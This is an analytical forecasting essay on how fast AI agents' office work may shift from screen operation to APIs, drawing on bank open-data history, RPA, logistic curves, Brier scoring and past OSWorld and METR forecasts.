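| Screen scraping | 80% | Not given | Not given | 50% |
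| API using the customer's password | 20% | Not given | Not given | 27% |
| API without the password | Under 1% | Under 1% | 9% | 24% |

Counting both kinds of API, the programmatic share rose from 20% to about 50% in three years, or ten percentage points a year. The CFPB regards password-based APIs as a stopgap. Excluding them, the share rose from under 1% to 24% in two years, or about 12 points a year.

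The number of scraping attempts probably grew by about a quarter from 2019 to 2022, even as scraping's share of all access attempts fell from 80% to 50%. The CFPB estimates that total attempts roughly doubled over that period.

The figures come from a sample of aggregators that the CFPB says is probably not representative, and they include failed attempts. CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), the final version of the rule, repeats them without adding a newer year, and the CFPB's announcement called scraping "still common". The series doesn't show whether APIs later replaced scraping or stayed at about half.

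Later counts from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), the industry body behind a shared bank-data API, suggest that API use kept growing. FDX (2020) reported more than 12 million consumers on its API that April. The count rose to 42 million accounts in autumn 2022 (Finextra, *FDX reports 42 million accounts using its API for financial data sharing*) and 114 million "customers connections" in spring 2025 (FDX, *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard*). The API therefore gained about 12 million a year in the first period and 29 million a year in the second, though the three counts use different units.

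None of these counts is a share, so they don't show whether APIs were still gaining on scraping.

The CFPB's shares of traffic also overstate how many banks had changed. At the end of 2022, only 5% to 10% of institutions holding customers' data offered an API that worked without the customer's password, but those APIs handled 24% of the year's attempts. The largest banks had moved first. Office software could follow the same pattern, with a few widely used products accounting for most of the early shift and thousands of smaller ones hardly changing.

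### What moved the banks

The American shift to APIs happened without a binding deadline. Congress gave consumers a right to their financial data in 2010, but the CFPB didn't propose detailed rules until October 2023, after the API share had reached half. The bureau thinks awareness of the coming rules may have helped. It also credits customers' demand for connected apps and the banks' wish for something safer and more efficient than scraping.

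The banks had good reasons to want that. A scraper holds the customer's password, can copy more data than it needs, and may misread a page after a redesign. It also adds traffic to the bank's systems. FDX estimated in 2020 that scraping sessions typically made up 25% to 40% of an institution's online logins. In late 2015 several large banks temporarily disrupted scraping, and around that time efforts to agree on API access sped up.

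Fees explain little of the change, because the CFPB found that banks rarely charged them. They could matter more from now on, because the CFPB plans to let banks charge once they have answered a certain number of requests for free, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026). Banks would then have a reason to offer APIs, but apps would have a reason to keep scraping.

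The law has also become less certain. The final rule's first deadline was 1 April 2026, but Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) reports that a federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing it, and in August the bureau sent a new proposal for White House review. PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms* suggests that the move to APIs may continue anyway through private contracts and shared standards. This is plausible because private contracts produced most of the rise up to 2022.

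### What a deadline did in Britain

Britain's largest banks opened their APIs in January 2018. PSD2, the EU payment rules that then applied in Britain, set dates for everyone else. Retail Banker International lists 14 March 2019 for interfaces that outside firms could test and 14 September 2019 for live use. Banks could keep access through their online banking pages as a fallback, provided they could tell who was logging in.

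Bird & Bird's *Extra time awarded by FCA for strong customer authentication* says most outside firms were still scraping in 2019. The rules threatened scraping more through a stronger login check than through a ban. A scraper couldn't pass the check while the customer was away. Pinsent Masons' *PSD2* reports that the UK's financial regulator feared services would fail, so it gave firms until 14 March 2020.

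Two months before that date, Gavin Littlejohn, who represented financial-technology firms, told a steering group that his "hunch" was that firms had moved about a third of scraping traffic to APIs. The Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which ran the British scheme, recorded this in its *Meeting Minutes* (2021). A third would be 17 percentage points a year since the APIs opened. This is one person's guess, and he had a stake in the matter. It also leaves out new apps that had used APIs from the start.

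Littlejohn blamed the banks' APIs. The group heard that credit-card and savings data had defects and that outages had reduced firms' confidence. OBIE's *Meeting Minutes* (2021) for 26 February say that almost all the firms were late and that several had begun large migrations only in the previous couple of weeks. Yet OBIE's *2020 breakthroughs* calls the final transition in March "uneventful".

If that is right, most of the remaining two-thirds either moved or stopped within about two months. Some of it probably stopped, since HSBC's representative said that certain firms found their services unprofitable and wouldn't pay for the move. When a scraping service closes, the API share rises even though no work has moved to an API.

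API traffic alone would have been a poor guide to how quickly scraping moved to APIs. British API calls for account data rose about 90-fold, from 66.8 million in 2018 to nearly 6 billion in 2020, close to the 98-fold rise in ChatGPT users' MCP calls in 2026. Littlejohn guessed that midway through the British rise, most scraping had not yet moved to APIs.

The deadline also applied only to payment accounts. OBIE (2019) noted that scraping was the only way for an app to reach savings accounts, mortgages, pensions and insurance. An app that showed all of a customer's money would have had to keep using both APIs and scraping.

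### Office scripts that keep running

Robotic process automation (RPA) follows a fixed script through other programs' screens, for example to copy invoice totals from emails into accounting software. It resembles AI agents more closely than bank scraping does in one respect, because RPA scripts change records as well as read them.

There is much less evidence on how quickly this move happened. There seems to be no public yearly count of RPA scripts that companies replaced after an API became available, so we can't use this case to estimate a rate in percentage points per year. Sales of RPA software wouldn't show the rate either, since a company can buy more of the software for new work while moving old work to APIs.

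Bank scrapers are also scripts that depend on a screen, so they give some idea of how long such scripts last. In the United States, scraping fell to half of access attempts about two decades after the first interfaces for developers, which the CFPB dates to the early 2000s. Most banks offered no suitable API for most of that time, though, so the British figures are a fairer test. If Littlejohn was right, about two-thirds of scraping traffic remained two years after the APIs launched.

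The likely reason is that a fixed script has no model fees, so replacing it saves little. If a script costs $0.02 a run, an API call costs $0.01 and the replacement costs $200 to build, the replacement would take 20,000 runs to pay for itself, compared with 288 in the earlier example of a screen agent. But if the software's maker also redesigns the screen twice a year and each repair to the script costs $100, the replacement pays for itself in about a year. Scripts should therefore last longest on old programs whose screens rarely change. The same goes for the saved procedures that some AI agents replay, since each replay costs little.

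A company can measure how long its own RPA scripts last after an API alternative becomes available, but it has to include the scripts still running. Suppose 100 scripts gained an API alternative three years ago, and the company has since retired 40 of them after an average of 18 months. Because the other 60 are still running, the median lifetime is more than three years, though nobody can say yet how much more. The 18-month average leaves out those 60 scripts, so it understates the typical lifetime.

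### Would AI agents move faster?

AI agents can write much of an integration, which the budgeting apps of 2019 could not. They can also switch between the screen and an API in the middle of a task. In Britain in February 2020, much of the remaining difficulty was communicating with customers during the move from screen automation to APIs. Once a company approves a new connector, its agent can use it for the next task. Products such as Claude Cowork already try connectors first.

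But writing the code was only part of the work. The CFPB estimated that a bank would need 2,600 to 5,200 hours of developers' time to build an interface. Aggregators reported a median of 385 staff hours to negotiate access with one bank, including time from lawyers, compliance staff and managers, and the bureau assumed that banks spent about as much time. A bank that spent 3,900 hours on building and negotiated ten agreements would therefore spend 7,750 hours in total. If coding agents cut the building time by 90% and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 4,240 hours, a saving of only 45%.

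Standard terms would help more with the rest. The CFPB expected its rule to cut the time spent on each agreement to about 80 hours, and one firm said there was essentially nothing to negotiate when a bank used an existing industry standard. MCP standardises how an agent calls a tool, but it doesn't settle who is liable for the agent's mistakes, such as paying the wrong invoice.

Old systems are slow to change as well. Small institutions told the CFPB that they kept their data on three to eight separate systems. For some, the cheapest way to get an API might be to replace their main banking software, which would cost $50,000 to $350,000 up front and up to $200,000 more to retrieve data from the old supplier. But when one supplier of banking software added an API, hundreds of small banks could get it at once. A supplier of payroll software could do the same for its customers.

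Three other differences suggest that agents will move more slowly than bank data did:

- Bank data is unusually uniform. Every bank has balances and transactions, so one standard can cover thousands of institutions. Expense forms and stock systems vary much more.
- Most of the bank traffic only read data. An agent that changes records needs broader permission, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts altogether.
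- The CFPB found "nearly universal consensus" that something safer should replace scraping. There is no such agreement about screen agents, which are also getting cheaper and more reliable.

The last difference matters most. Banks and apps took three years to go from 20% to 50%, even though almost nobody defended the method they were leaving.

### A range of speeds

The table gives the time for the programmatic share to rise from 20% to 50%, the same range as in the American data. This is the share of completed agent tasks outside software development, weighted by the hours a person would need to do them. The speeds are a judgement based on one well-measured case, one rough British estimate and the differences described above.

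| Speed | Time from 20% to 50% | Average points per year | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18 months | 20 | Makers of the main office programs open nearly complete APIs on standard terms, and agents use them by default |
| Middle | 4 years | 7.5 | Popular products open up quickly, while contracts and old systems hold back the rest |
| Slow | 10 years | 3 | Companies add APIs mainly when they replace old software |
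| Stalled | Never | About 0 | Screen agents are good enough that few companies pay for anything else |

The middle speed is a little slower than the rate in American bank data, because the lack of consensus and the variety of office software probably outweigh the time agents save on coding. The fast speed is twice the American rate and slightly above Littlejohn's estimate for Britain. A forecaster should also allow for a fall in the share of work done through APIs, since agents may take on new screen work faster than old work moves to APIs.

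These speeds apply to the middle of a change. A share usually moves more slowly near 0% or 100%, which a growth curve can allow for. The speeds are also averages over several years, and a deadline can make a single year differ greatly from the average. In January 2020, the British average of a third in two years implied that the remaining two-thirds would take until 2024, but by OBIE's account the firms were largely finished by the end of March 2020.

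## Turning the evidence into dated probabilities

Historical speeds alone aren't enough to answer a forecasting question with a specific date. If agents do 42% of some set of tasks through code or APIs today, that share would be about 45% in a year at the slow speed and above 60% at the fast one. To narrow the range, a forecaster needs a fixed set of tasks, the current share for that set, and some idea of what would change it.

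Suppose a group of offices gives agents 400 jobs in December 2026, including expense claims, invoices, customer records, slide decks and bookings, but no software development. The offices will repeat the jobs in June and December 2027 with the newest agents and the same labelling rules. They weight each job by the hours a person would need for it. The programmatic share here is the weighted share of completed jobs that agents finish by programmatic operation alone. Published usage figures don't separate the two routes, so the inputs below are invented, and an office could replace them with its own.

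### Access and take-up

The share is the product of two factors:

programmatic share = access × take-up.

Access is the share of jobs for which agents have a usable code or API route from start to finish. It is stricter than coverage because a job with ten operations doesn't count if one is unavailable. Take-up is the share of those jobs that agents complete using only that route.

If access is 60% and take-up is 70% in December 2026, the programmatic share is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. If access rises to 75% and take-up to 80% over the next year, the share becomes 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Agents do the remaining jobs on the screen or by combining both routes.

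Forecasting the factors separately helps because they change for different reasons. Access rises when a software maker publishes a missing function or a security team issues a key. Take-up depends more on the model, the harness and the product's default settings. In this example, the rise in access alone would bring the share to 52.5%, and the rise in take-up alone to 48%.

A product launch can add less access than it appears to. Salesforce announced a "headless" product in April 2026, but Amble (2026), in *Is Software Losing Its Head?*, points out that the APIs behind it had largely existed for years. For an office whose developers already used those APIs, the launch is no reason to change the access figure. An office without developers might gain more from the MCP servers that Salesforce hosts. IDC (2026) dates their beta to October 2025 and their general availability to 2026.

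Take-up is the less certain of the two factors. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 worked mainly by code in 71% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14%. These figures only approximate take-up, because the attempts include tasks with no complete programmatic route and working "mainly" by code is a looser standard than working by code alone. But if take-up were 14% instead of 70%, the share in this example would be 8% instead of 42%. Changing AI supplier could easily shift an office's share more than a year of new APIs would.

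The product is exact only when take-up is measured on completed jobs. Suppose agents attempt 42% of jobs by code alone and succeed at 90% of those and 75% of the rest. Code alone then accounts for 46% of completed jobs (0.378 / 0.813).

### Drawing a curve through two dates

A share can't keep rising by 18 points a year, because it would pass 100% in early 2030. Forecasters often use a logistic curve instead, which is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, fastest at the halfway mark, and slowly again near the top. The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share divided by what is left:

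log-odds = ln(share / (1 − share)).

On a logistic curve, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. In the example, they are ln(0.42 / 0.58) = −0.323 in December 2026 and ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405 in December 2027, a rise of 0.728. A share of 70% has log-odds of 0.847, which is 0.442 higher than in December 2027. At the same pace, that rise takes 0.442 / 0.728 = 0.61 years, or about seven months, so the share reaches 70% in July 2028.

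For June 2027, the forecaster adds half a year's rise to the starting value, which gives 0.041, and converts it back:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.041)) ≈ 0.51.

A logistic curve will pass through any two points like these, so the fit is no evidence that the share will follow it. Small errors in the starting share also change the timing. The curve would take about six months to get from 60% to 70% if the share in December 2026 were 37%, and about ten months if it were 47%.

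Access also limits the share, which can't exceed 80% if a fifth of the jobs never get a complete programmatic route. On a curve that levels off at 80%, the rise from 60% to 70% takes about ten months instead of seven. The June 2027 estimate barely changes, at 52%, so the limit matters much more for forecasts several years out.

### Low, middle and high cases

An 18-point rise in one year is close to the fast speed in the historical comparison, so it fits the high case better than the middle one. The middle case below rises by 7.5 points, to match the middle historical speed.

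| Case | Access, December 2027 | Take-up, December 2027 | Share, June 2027 | Share, December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62% | 65% | 41% | 40% |
| Middle | 66% | 75% | 46% | 49.5% |
| High | 75% | 80% | 51% | 60% |

In the low case, offices gain a few new ways for agents to use code and APIs, but screen operation becomes cheaper and more reliable, so agents use the screen for more of the jobs they could do through code or APIs. The share of jobs done through code and APIs falls slightly even though access to them has risen.

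Starting from the middle case, five more points of access would add 3.75 points to the share, and five more points of take-up would add 3.3. Changes in the two factors can also offset each other. With the high case's access and the low case's take-up, the share would be 49% (0.75 × 0.65), almost the same as in the middle case. Nobody could tell from the total that APIs had spread quickly while agents used them less, so offices that publish the share should also publish both factors.

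### Should faster AI progress bring the dates forward?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

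Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. But METR's researchers saw that evidence and report no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

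The simplest way to apply METR's estimate would be to halve every waiting time. In the high case, the share would then reach 70% in September 2027 instead of July 2028.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a good reason not to do this. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading agents had written. Narayanan had argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

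The disagreement is smaller for this forecast than it first appears. METR measured how fast models improve, and many office jobs, such as entering an invoice, are well specified enough for that to be relevant. But a better model can't approve its own access to the accounts system. Suppose 40% of the time needed to move a job off the screen goes on waiting for better or cheaper AI, and 60% on contracts, security reviews and replacing old systems. If AI improves twice as fast, a change that would have taken a year takes

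0.60 + 0.40 / 2 = 0.80 years,

or a little under ten months. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it takes between ten and eleven months. Even if the AI part took no time at all, the change would still take more than seven. In the high case, doubling the speed of AI progress would bring the 70% date forward from July to March 2028.

The 60% isn't fixed either. Kapoor and colleagues note that clinical trials limit how fast new drugs reach patients, and argue that people who identify such a bottleneck should ask how to loosen it. Negotiating contracts is a similar bottleneck. The CFPB expected its rule to make agreements over bank data much quicker to negotiate. If software makers adopted standard terms for agents, the forecast dates could become earlier by more than they would with a better model.

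A forecaster should also avoid counting the same acceleration twice. METR measures the faster pace from October 2025 onwards, so any trend based on 2026 data already includes it. The middle case relies mainly on bank data from before 2023, so a small adjustment for the faster pace is reasonable. Dividing the middle case's 7.5-point rise by 0.80 gives a rise of 9.4 points and a share of about 51% at the end of 2027.

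But faster progress helps screen agents too. A model that can write a payroll connector in an afternoon can also click through the payroll program reliably, so the office has less reason to want the connector. This could cancel the extra two points or outweigh them. It's hard to know which effect will be larger, so the forecast below keeps the middle case at 49.5% and allows a wider range around it.

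### From cases to probabilities

The three cases need probabilities attached before they can be used to estimate how likely the share is to exceed a given threshold. The forecast gives the share roughly a one-in-eight chance of ending 2027 below the low case and the same chance of ending above the high case. The share's log-odds then approximately follow a normal distribution centred on −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

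For June, the centre is −0.17. The spread should be smaller because there is less time for surprises. If surprises in the two halves of the year are independent, the standard deviation for six months is 0.35 / √2, or about 0.25.

To find the chance of a share above 60% in December, the forecaster measures how far that threshold is from the centre:

(0.405 + 0.02) / 0.35 ≈ 1.21 standard deviations.

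About 11% of a normal distribution is higher than that. The same calculation gives the other probabilities.

| Programmatic share of the 400 jobs | June 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | 83% | 86% |
| Above 50% | 25% | 48% |
| Above 60% | 1% | 11% |
| Above 70% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The estimate in the last row is too confident because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the labelling rules fail on new kinds of agent, or that most of the offices switch to the same new product in one month. A better probability for 70% in December would be about 3%.

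These probabilities also depend heavily on the starting share. If the offices had started at 30% and their log-odds rose by the same amount, the chance of passing 50% by December would drop from 48% to about 6%. Labelling a few hundred real jobs now to measure that share would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the curve.

### What other forecasters have predicted

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this exact share, but several people and firms have predicted related changes. The research firm Gartner has forecast changes in demand for APIs (Gartner, 2024), in the applications people use (Gartner, 2025), and in where software carries out work (Gartner, 2026). A CISOUpdate newsletter relays another Gartner forecast, about who will use APIs. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* includes a forecast about MCP servers. Software executives make bolder predictions in Axios' *Software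 needs to evolve to make way for the agents* (2026).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, March 2024 | AI will produce "more than 30% of the increase in demand" for APIs | 2026 | Sells research to technology companies |
| Gartner, August 2025 | "a third of user experiences will shift from native applications to agentic front ends" | 2028 | Same |
| Forrester, for 2026 | "Thirty percent of enterprise app vendors will launch their own MCP servers" | 2026 | Sells research and advice |
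| Gartner, April 2026 | "Execution will gradually move out of traditional interfaces" | No date | Sells research to technology companies |
| Gartner, relayed by CISOUpdate, undated | At 80% of organizations, agents will "consume the majority of their APIs" | 2028 | The newsletter promotes Gartner's report |
| Aaron Levie of Box, quoted by Axios, May 2026 | "Agents won't be using your UI, they'll be talking to your APIs" | No date | Runs a company that sells software with an API |

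Forrester's prediction is the most useful for estimating access, though an MCP server may offer only a few of a product's functions. The forecast that agents will be the main users of APIs does not measure how agents do most of their work. Even if agents make 900 of an organization's 1,000 API calls, they could still do most of their jobs by clicking. Gartner's "agentic front ends" concern what people use to give instructions, so an employee might stop opening the expense system while an agent still clicks through it for them.

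Levie comes closest to predicting a complete takeover by APIs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly told Axios that he expects agents dealing with each other to communicate efficiently without imitating clicks. That is plausible when both sides are agents, but it doesn't apply to an agent using an old payroll program.

Several of these forecasts would be hard to score even with perfect data. Gartner predicted in 2025 that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, but elsewhere in the same press release it wrote "up to 40%", which a result of 12% would satisfy. Gartner later estimated that "up to" $234 billion of spending would be exposed by 2030 to agents that work across several systems, as reported by Davison (2026) in *AI threatens $234bn in enterprise application software spend*, but spending can be exposed without being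 cut. Sandle (2026), in *Enterprise software is becoming invisible as AI agents take over the interface*, writes that by 2027 the familiar business application "may increasingly retreat into the background", which would be difficult to prove wrong.

The research firms' expectations fit the middle case better than the high one. Gartner says the change will happen "gradually", and Forrester names fragmented data and the lack of standard business processes as significant hurdles. Forrester also expected companies to defer a quarter of their planned AI spending from 2026 to 2027. That delay would lower the current share but might speed up the change next year, so it is as much a reason to widen the range as to forecast slow change.

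Forecasts about screen operation have a more informative record. In *The Rise of Computer Use and Agentic Coworkers* (August 2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues expected screen agents to become substantially more capable and efficient within 6 to 18 months. They work at the venture-capital firm a16z and invited founders building such agents to get in touch, so they had an interest in optimism. Around the same time, the computer-use researcher Yu Su wrote in *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025) that agents might "fall short of true autonomy for years to come". He noted that many uses need a success rate of about 95%, while agents managed 30% to 60% on academic benchmarks.

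The investors have been more accurate so far on short tasks. The best agents now score above 90% on the original OSWorld, and the cost of a task has fallen sharply. Su may still be right about long tasks, since Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks in a modified version of OSWorld 2.0. A forecast that APIs must take over because agents can't operate screens already looks weak. The investors expected agents to use both, and recommended MCP calls wherever possible to save time and money, with the screen for software whose APIs are missing or limited.

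### The three outcomes and what would change them

A single year is too short to tell a stall from a pause, so these definitions use the same 400 jobs in December 2029:

- **Takeover:** agents complete at least 70% of the weighted total by programmatic operation alone.
- **Stall:** the programmatic share is less than five points above its 2026 level of 42%, and agents do most of the remaining work entirely on screen.
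- **Lasting mixture:** anything else.

If access and take-up kept rising as they do in the middle case, they would reach 78% and 85% by then, which would make the share 66%. Extending the logistic curve gives almost the same result, 64%. With a spread that grows as before, the share has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 70% and a 12% chance of staying below 47%.

Both figures need adjusting. Takeover is less likely than the curve implies, because the jobs that still lack a programmatic route in 2029 will probably be the hardest to move. *Why I'm Still Bullish on GUI Agents in 2026* describes one example, a decades-old finance program that has no public API and that employees can open only through a remote desktop. The calculation also treats each year's surprises as independent, but a stall could sustain itself. If screen agents are good enough that offices stop asking for connectors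 in 2027, software makers will have less reason to build them in 2028.

With those adjustments, the forecast is 25% for takeover, 15% for a stall and 60% for a lasting mixture. The mixture has the highest probability partly because it is defined most broadly.

| Outcome | Would make it more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Makers of payroll and accounting software release APIs that can change records, and offices approve them within weeks | Access hardly rises between December 2026 and June 2027 |
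| Stall | Agents that have both routes choose the screen more often as their screen skills improve | Offices move jobs to a new connector even though agents were already doing them well on screen |
| Lasting mixture | Access rises, but the share of jobs that use both routes stays the same | Jobs that used both routes become fully programmatic once somebody adds the missing function |

The best early evidence would come from jobs that agents already do well on screen and that then gain a usable API. Suppose 40 of the 400 jobs meet that description by June 2027. If agents have switched to the API for 35 of them, a stall looks much less likely. If agents have switched for only five and the offices are content with that, screen operation is probably good enough to hold back the move to APIs, and the forecaster should lower the take-up forecast for December.

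Software makers could also restrict access after opening it. Gartner thinks established suppliers may try to close their systems to keep control, though it warns that customers may bypass them with software they trust more. If a supplier closed its API but couldn't block screen agents, jobs would move back to the screen, making a mixture or a stall more likely. If it blocked both, people would have to do those jobs themselves, and the programmatic share of the agents' remaining work could rise even though they were doing less.

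## Scoring short-range forecasts and revising them

Nobody can score the December 2029 forecast for another three years. Forecasts for the next six or twelve months can show sooner whether the method works, as long as the forecaster records each probability beforehand.

### The Brier score and two simple rivals

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

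The earlier forecast for the 400 office jobs gave an 86% chance that the programmatic share would be above 40% in December 2027 and an 11% chance that it would be above 60%. If the share turns out to be 52%, the first question resolves YES and the second NO:

(0.86 − 1)² ≈ 0.020

(0.11 − 0)² ≈ 0.012

The average score is 0.016. If the share were 38%, the first forecast would score 0.74, because squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Squaring also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and a worse score of 0.25 by stating 90%.

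The average score of 0.016 doesn't show that the forecaster is well calibrated (that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time), even though it looks excellent, because the same number settled both questions. Adding thresholds of 50% and 70% would produce four scores but hardly any more evidence, because that number would settle those questions too.

Even when questions are independent, it takes a long time to tell whether a forecaster is well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives ten events an 80% chance each will see six or fewer happen about 12% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" events happen 60% of the time will see eight or more out of ten happen about 17% of the time. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has only 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit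 rate also can't measure calibration unless each prediction came with a probability.

A forecaster should compare the score with those of two very simple methods, one that assumes no change and one that assumes the recent trend continues. For the 400 jobs, a no-change forecast centred on 42%, with the same spread as before, gives an 18% chance of a share above 50%, compared with 48% in the main forecast. If the final share is 52%, the main forecast scores 0.27 and the no-change forecast 0.67. If it is 46%, they score 0.23 and 0.03 respectively.

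The trend forecast requires a second measurement. If the share is 45% in June 2027, extending a straight line through the two measurements gives 48% in December. If the main forecast can't beat both simple methods over several rounds, the work on access and take-up isn't making it more accurate.

### What people predicted for OSWorld in 2025

Forecasts of the programmatic share seem to have no track record, but several people predicted what the best OSWorld score would be at the end of 2025. Their predictions show how well people can forecast a fast-moving measure of computer use a few months ahead, although they were forecasts of agents' skill, not of whether agents would use screens or code and APIs.

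The best verified result of the year was 72.6%, from Simular's Agent S3 running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Yutori dates the result to 11 December.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The best score on the OSWorld benchmark was then 24.5%, up from 12.2% in April 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. Respondents who expected slow progress tended to argue that language models were weak at tasks involving images. Epoch AI thinks they overstated this obstacle, partly because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface.

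By the middle of 2025 the best score was 45%, and a commenter in an online discussion extrapolated naively from it. Among 73 sample tasks, the one at the 45th percentile took about 27 actions. If the length of task that agents could handle doubled every three months, it would reach about 100 actions by December, which would cover about 80% of the tasks. The commenter thought this sounded high. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 72.3% in June, from only 11 forecasters.

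| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Made | Predicted score | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | December 2024 | 24.5% | 48 too low |
| Straight line from April 2024 | December 2024 | 43% | 30 too low |
| AI Digest survey median | Winter 2024–25 | 60% | 13 too low |
| No change | Mid-2025 | 45% | 28 too low |
| Straight line from December 2024 | Mid-2025 | 65.5% | 7 too low |
| Commenter's extrapolation | Mid-2025 | About 80% | 7 too high |
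| Metaculus median | June 2025 | 72.3% | Under 1 |

The survey's respondents clearly beat both simple methods. The commenter only matched the straight line, and that result depended on how people count actions. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task needs six actions and only about 12% need more than 20. Quadrupling six gives 24, so the commenter's method would have predicted a score of nearly 90% with these counts.

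The survey also illustrates the problem with linked forecasts. About 86% of the 127 valid 80% ranges that respondents gave for OSWorld contained the outcome, but this is weak evidence of good calibration because one result settled all 127. For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome. The median respondent expected $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did. The programmatic share of office work is more like revenue than a benchmark score because it depends on what companies buy and allow, so forecasts of it should have wider ranges.

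### The computer-use predictions in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop, predicted in its footnotes that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025 and that a later model, called Agent-1, would score 80%.

Verified scores first passed 65% on 4 October 2025, when an earlier version of Agent S3 reached 69.9%. How late that was depends on the meaning of "mid-2025", which *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) calls fairly ambiguous. The AI 2027 scenario came out on 3 April. If the deadline was the end of August, agents took 184 days to pass 65% instead of the predicted 150, or about 82% of the predicted pace. If it was the end of June, the pace was only 48% of that predicted.

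*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used the August reading and judged the prediction late by weeks rather than months. A reader objected that the scenario referred to the original OSWorld, on which the best score might have been only about 56%.

Verified scores first passed 80% on 20 April 2026. In the scenario, a fictional company finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. A public leaderboard can't show when a real company first had such a model, because companies test models internally before releasing them.

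*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure combines measures as different as revenue and computing power, so it isn't a grade for computer use. The paper averages by category, partly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%.

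### METR's task-length trend

METR, the group that assessed Anthropic's rate of progress, has a more general way to extend a trend. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them much faster than people do.

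*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at a similar rate but was about five times shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined measurements on a larger set of tasks with the old ones for early models, and the doubling time was still 196 days. To extend the trend, a forecaster uses

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months).

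Most of these tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields in 2025, it found similar exponential growth but very different starting points. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which would correspond to 1.4 to 3.4 minutes of visual computer use.

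OSWorld scores at the time were consistent with that gap. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that the median OSWorld task took people about 112 seconds, yet the best systems scored a little over 40%. Anyone who applied the software horizon directly would have expected agents to pass nearly all of these tasks.

A commenter in the mid-2025 discussion used a separate trend for computer use. If the horizon doubled about every four months, it would reach eight minutes by December. About 69% of OSWorld tasks took people under three minutes, so the commenter predicted a score above 80%.

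This was too high partly because an agent with an eight-minute horizon still fails many shorter tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's software tests, the curve for a task of length *t* and a horizon *h* is roughly

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^0.86).

With *h* at eight minutes, the success rate is about 92% on a 30-second task, 77% on a two-minute task and 56% on a six-minute task. If those lengths represent OSWorld's easy, medium and hard tasks, the overall score is about 75%, close to the real 72.6%.

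The close match is partly luck. An eight-minute horizon in December implies a horizon of about 2.8 minutes in mid-2025, for which the same curve would have given a score of 57% instead of the actual 45%. A starting horizon of about a minute and a half fits the 45% but leads to only 64% by December. The trend method correctly predicted that scores would rise quickly, but converting a horizon into a score could easily introduce an error of ten percentage points.

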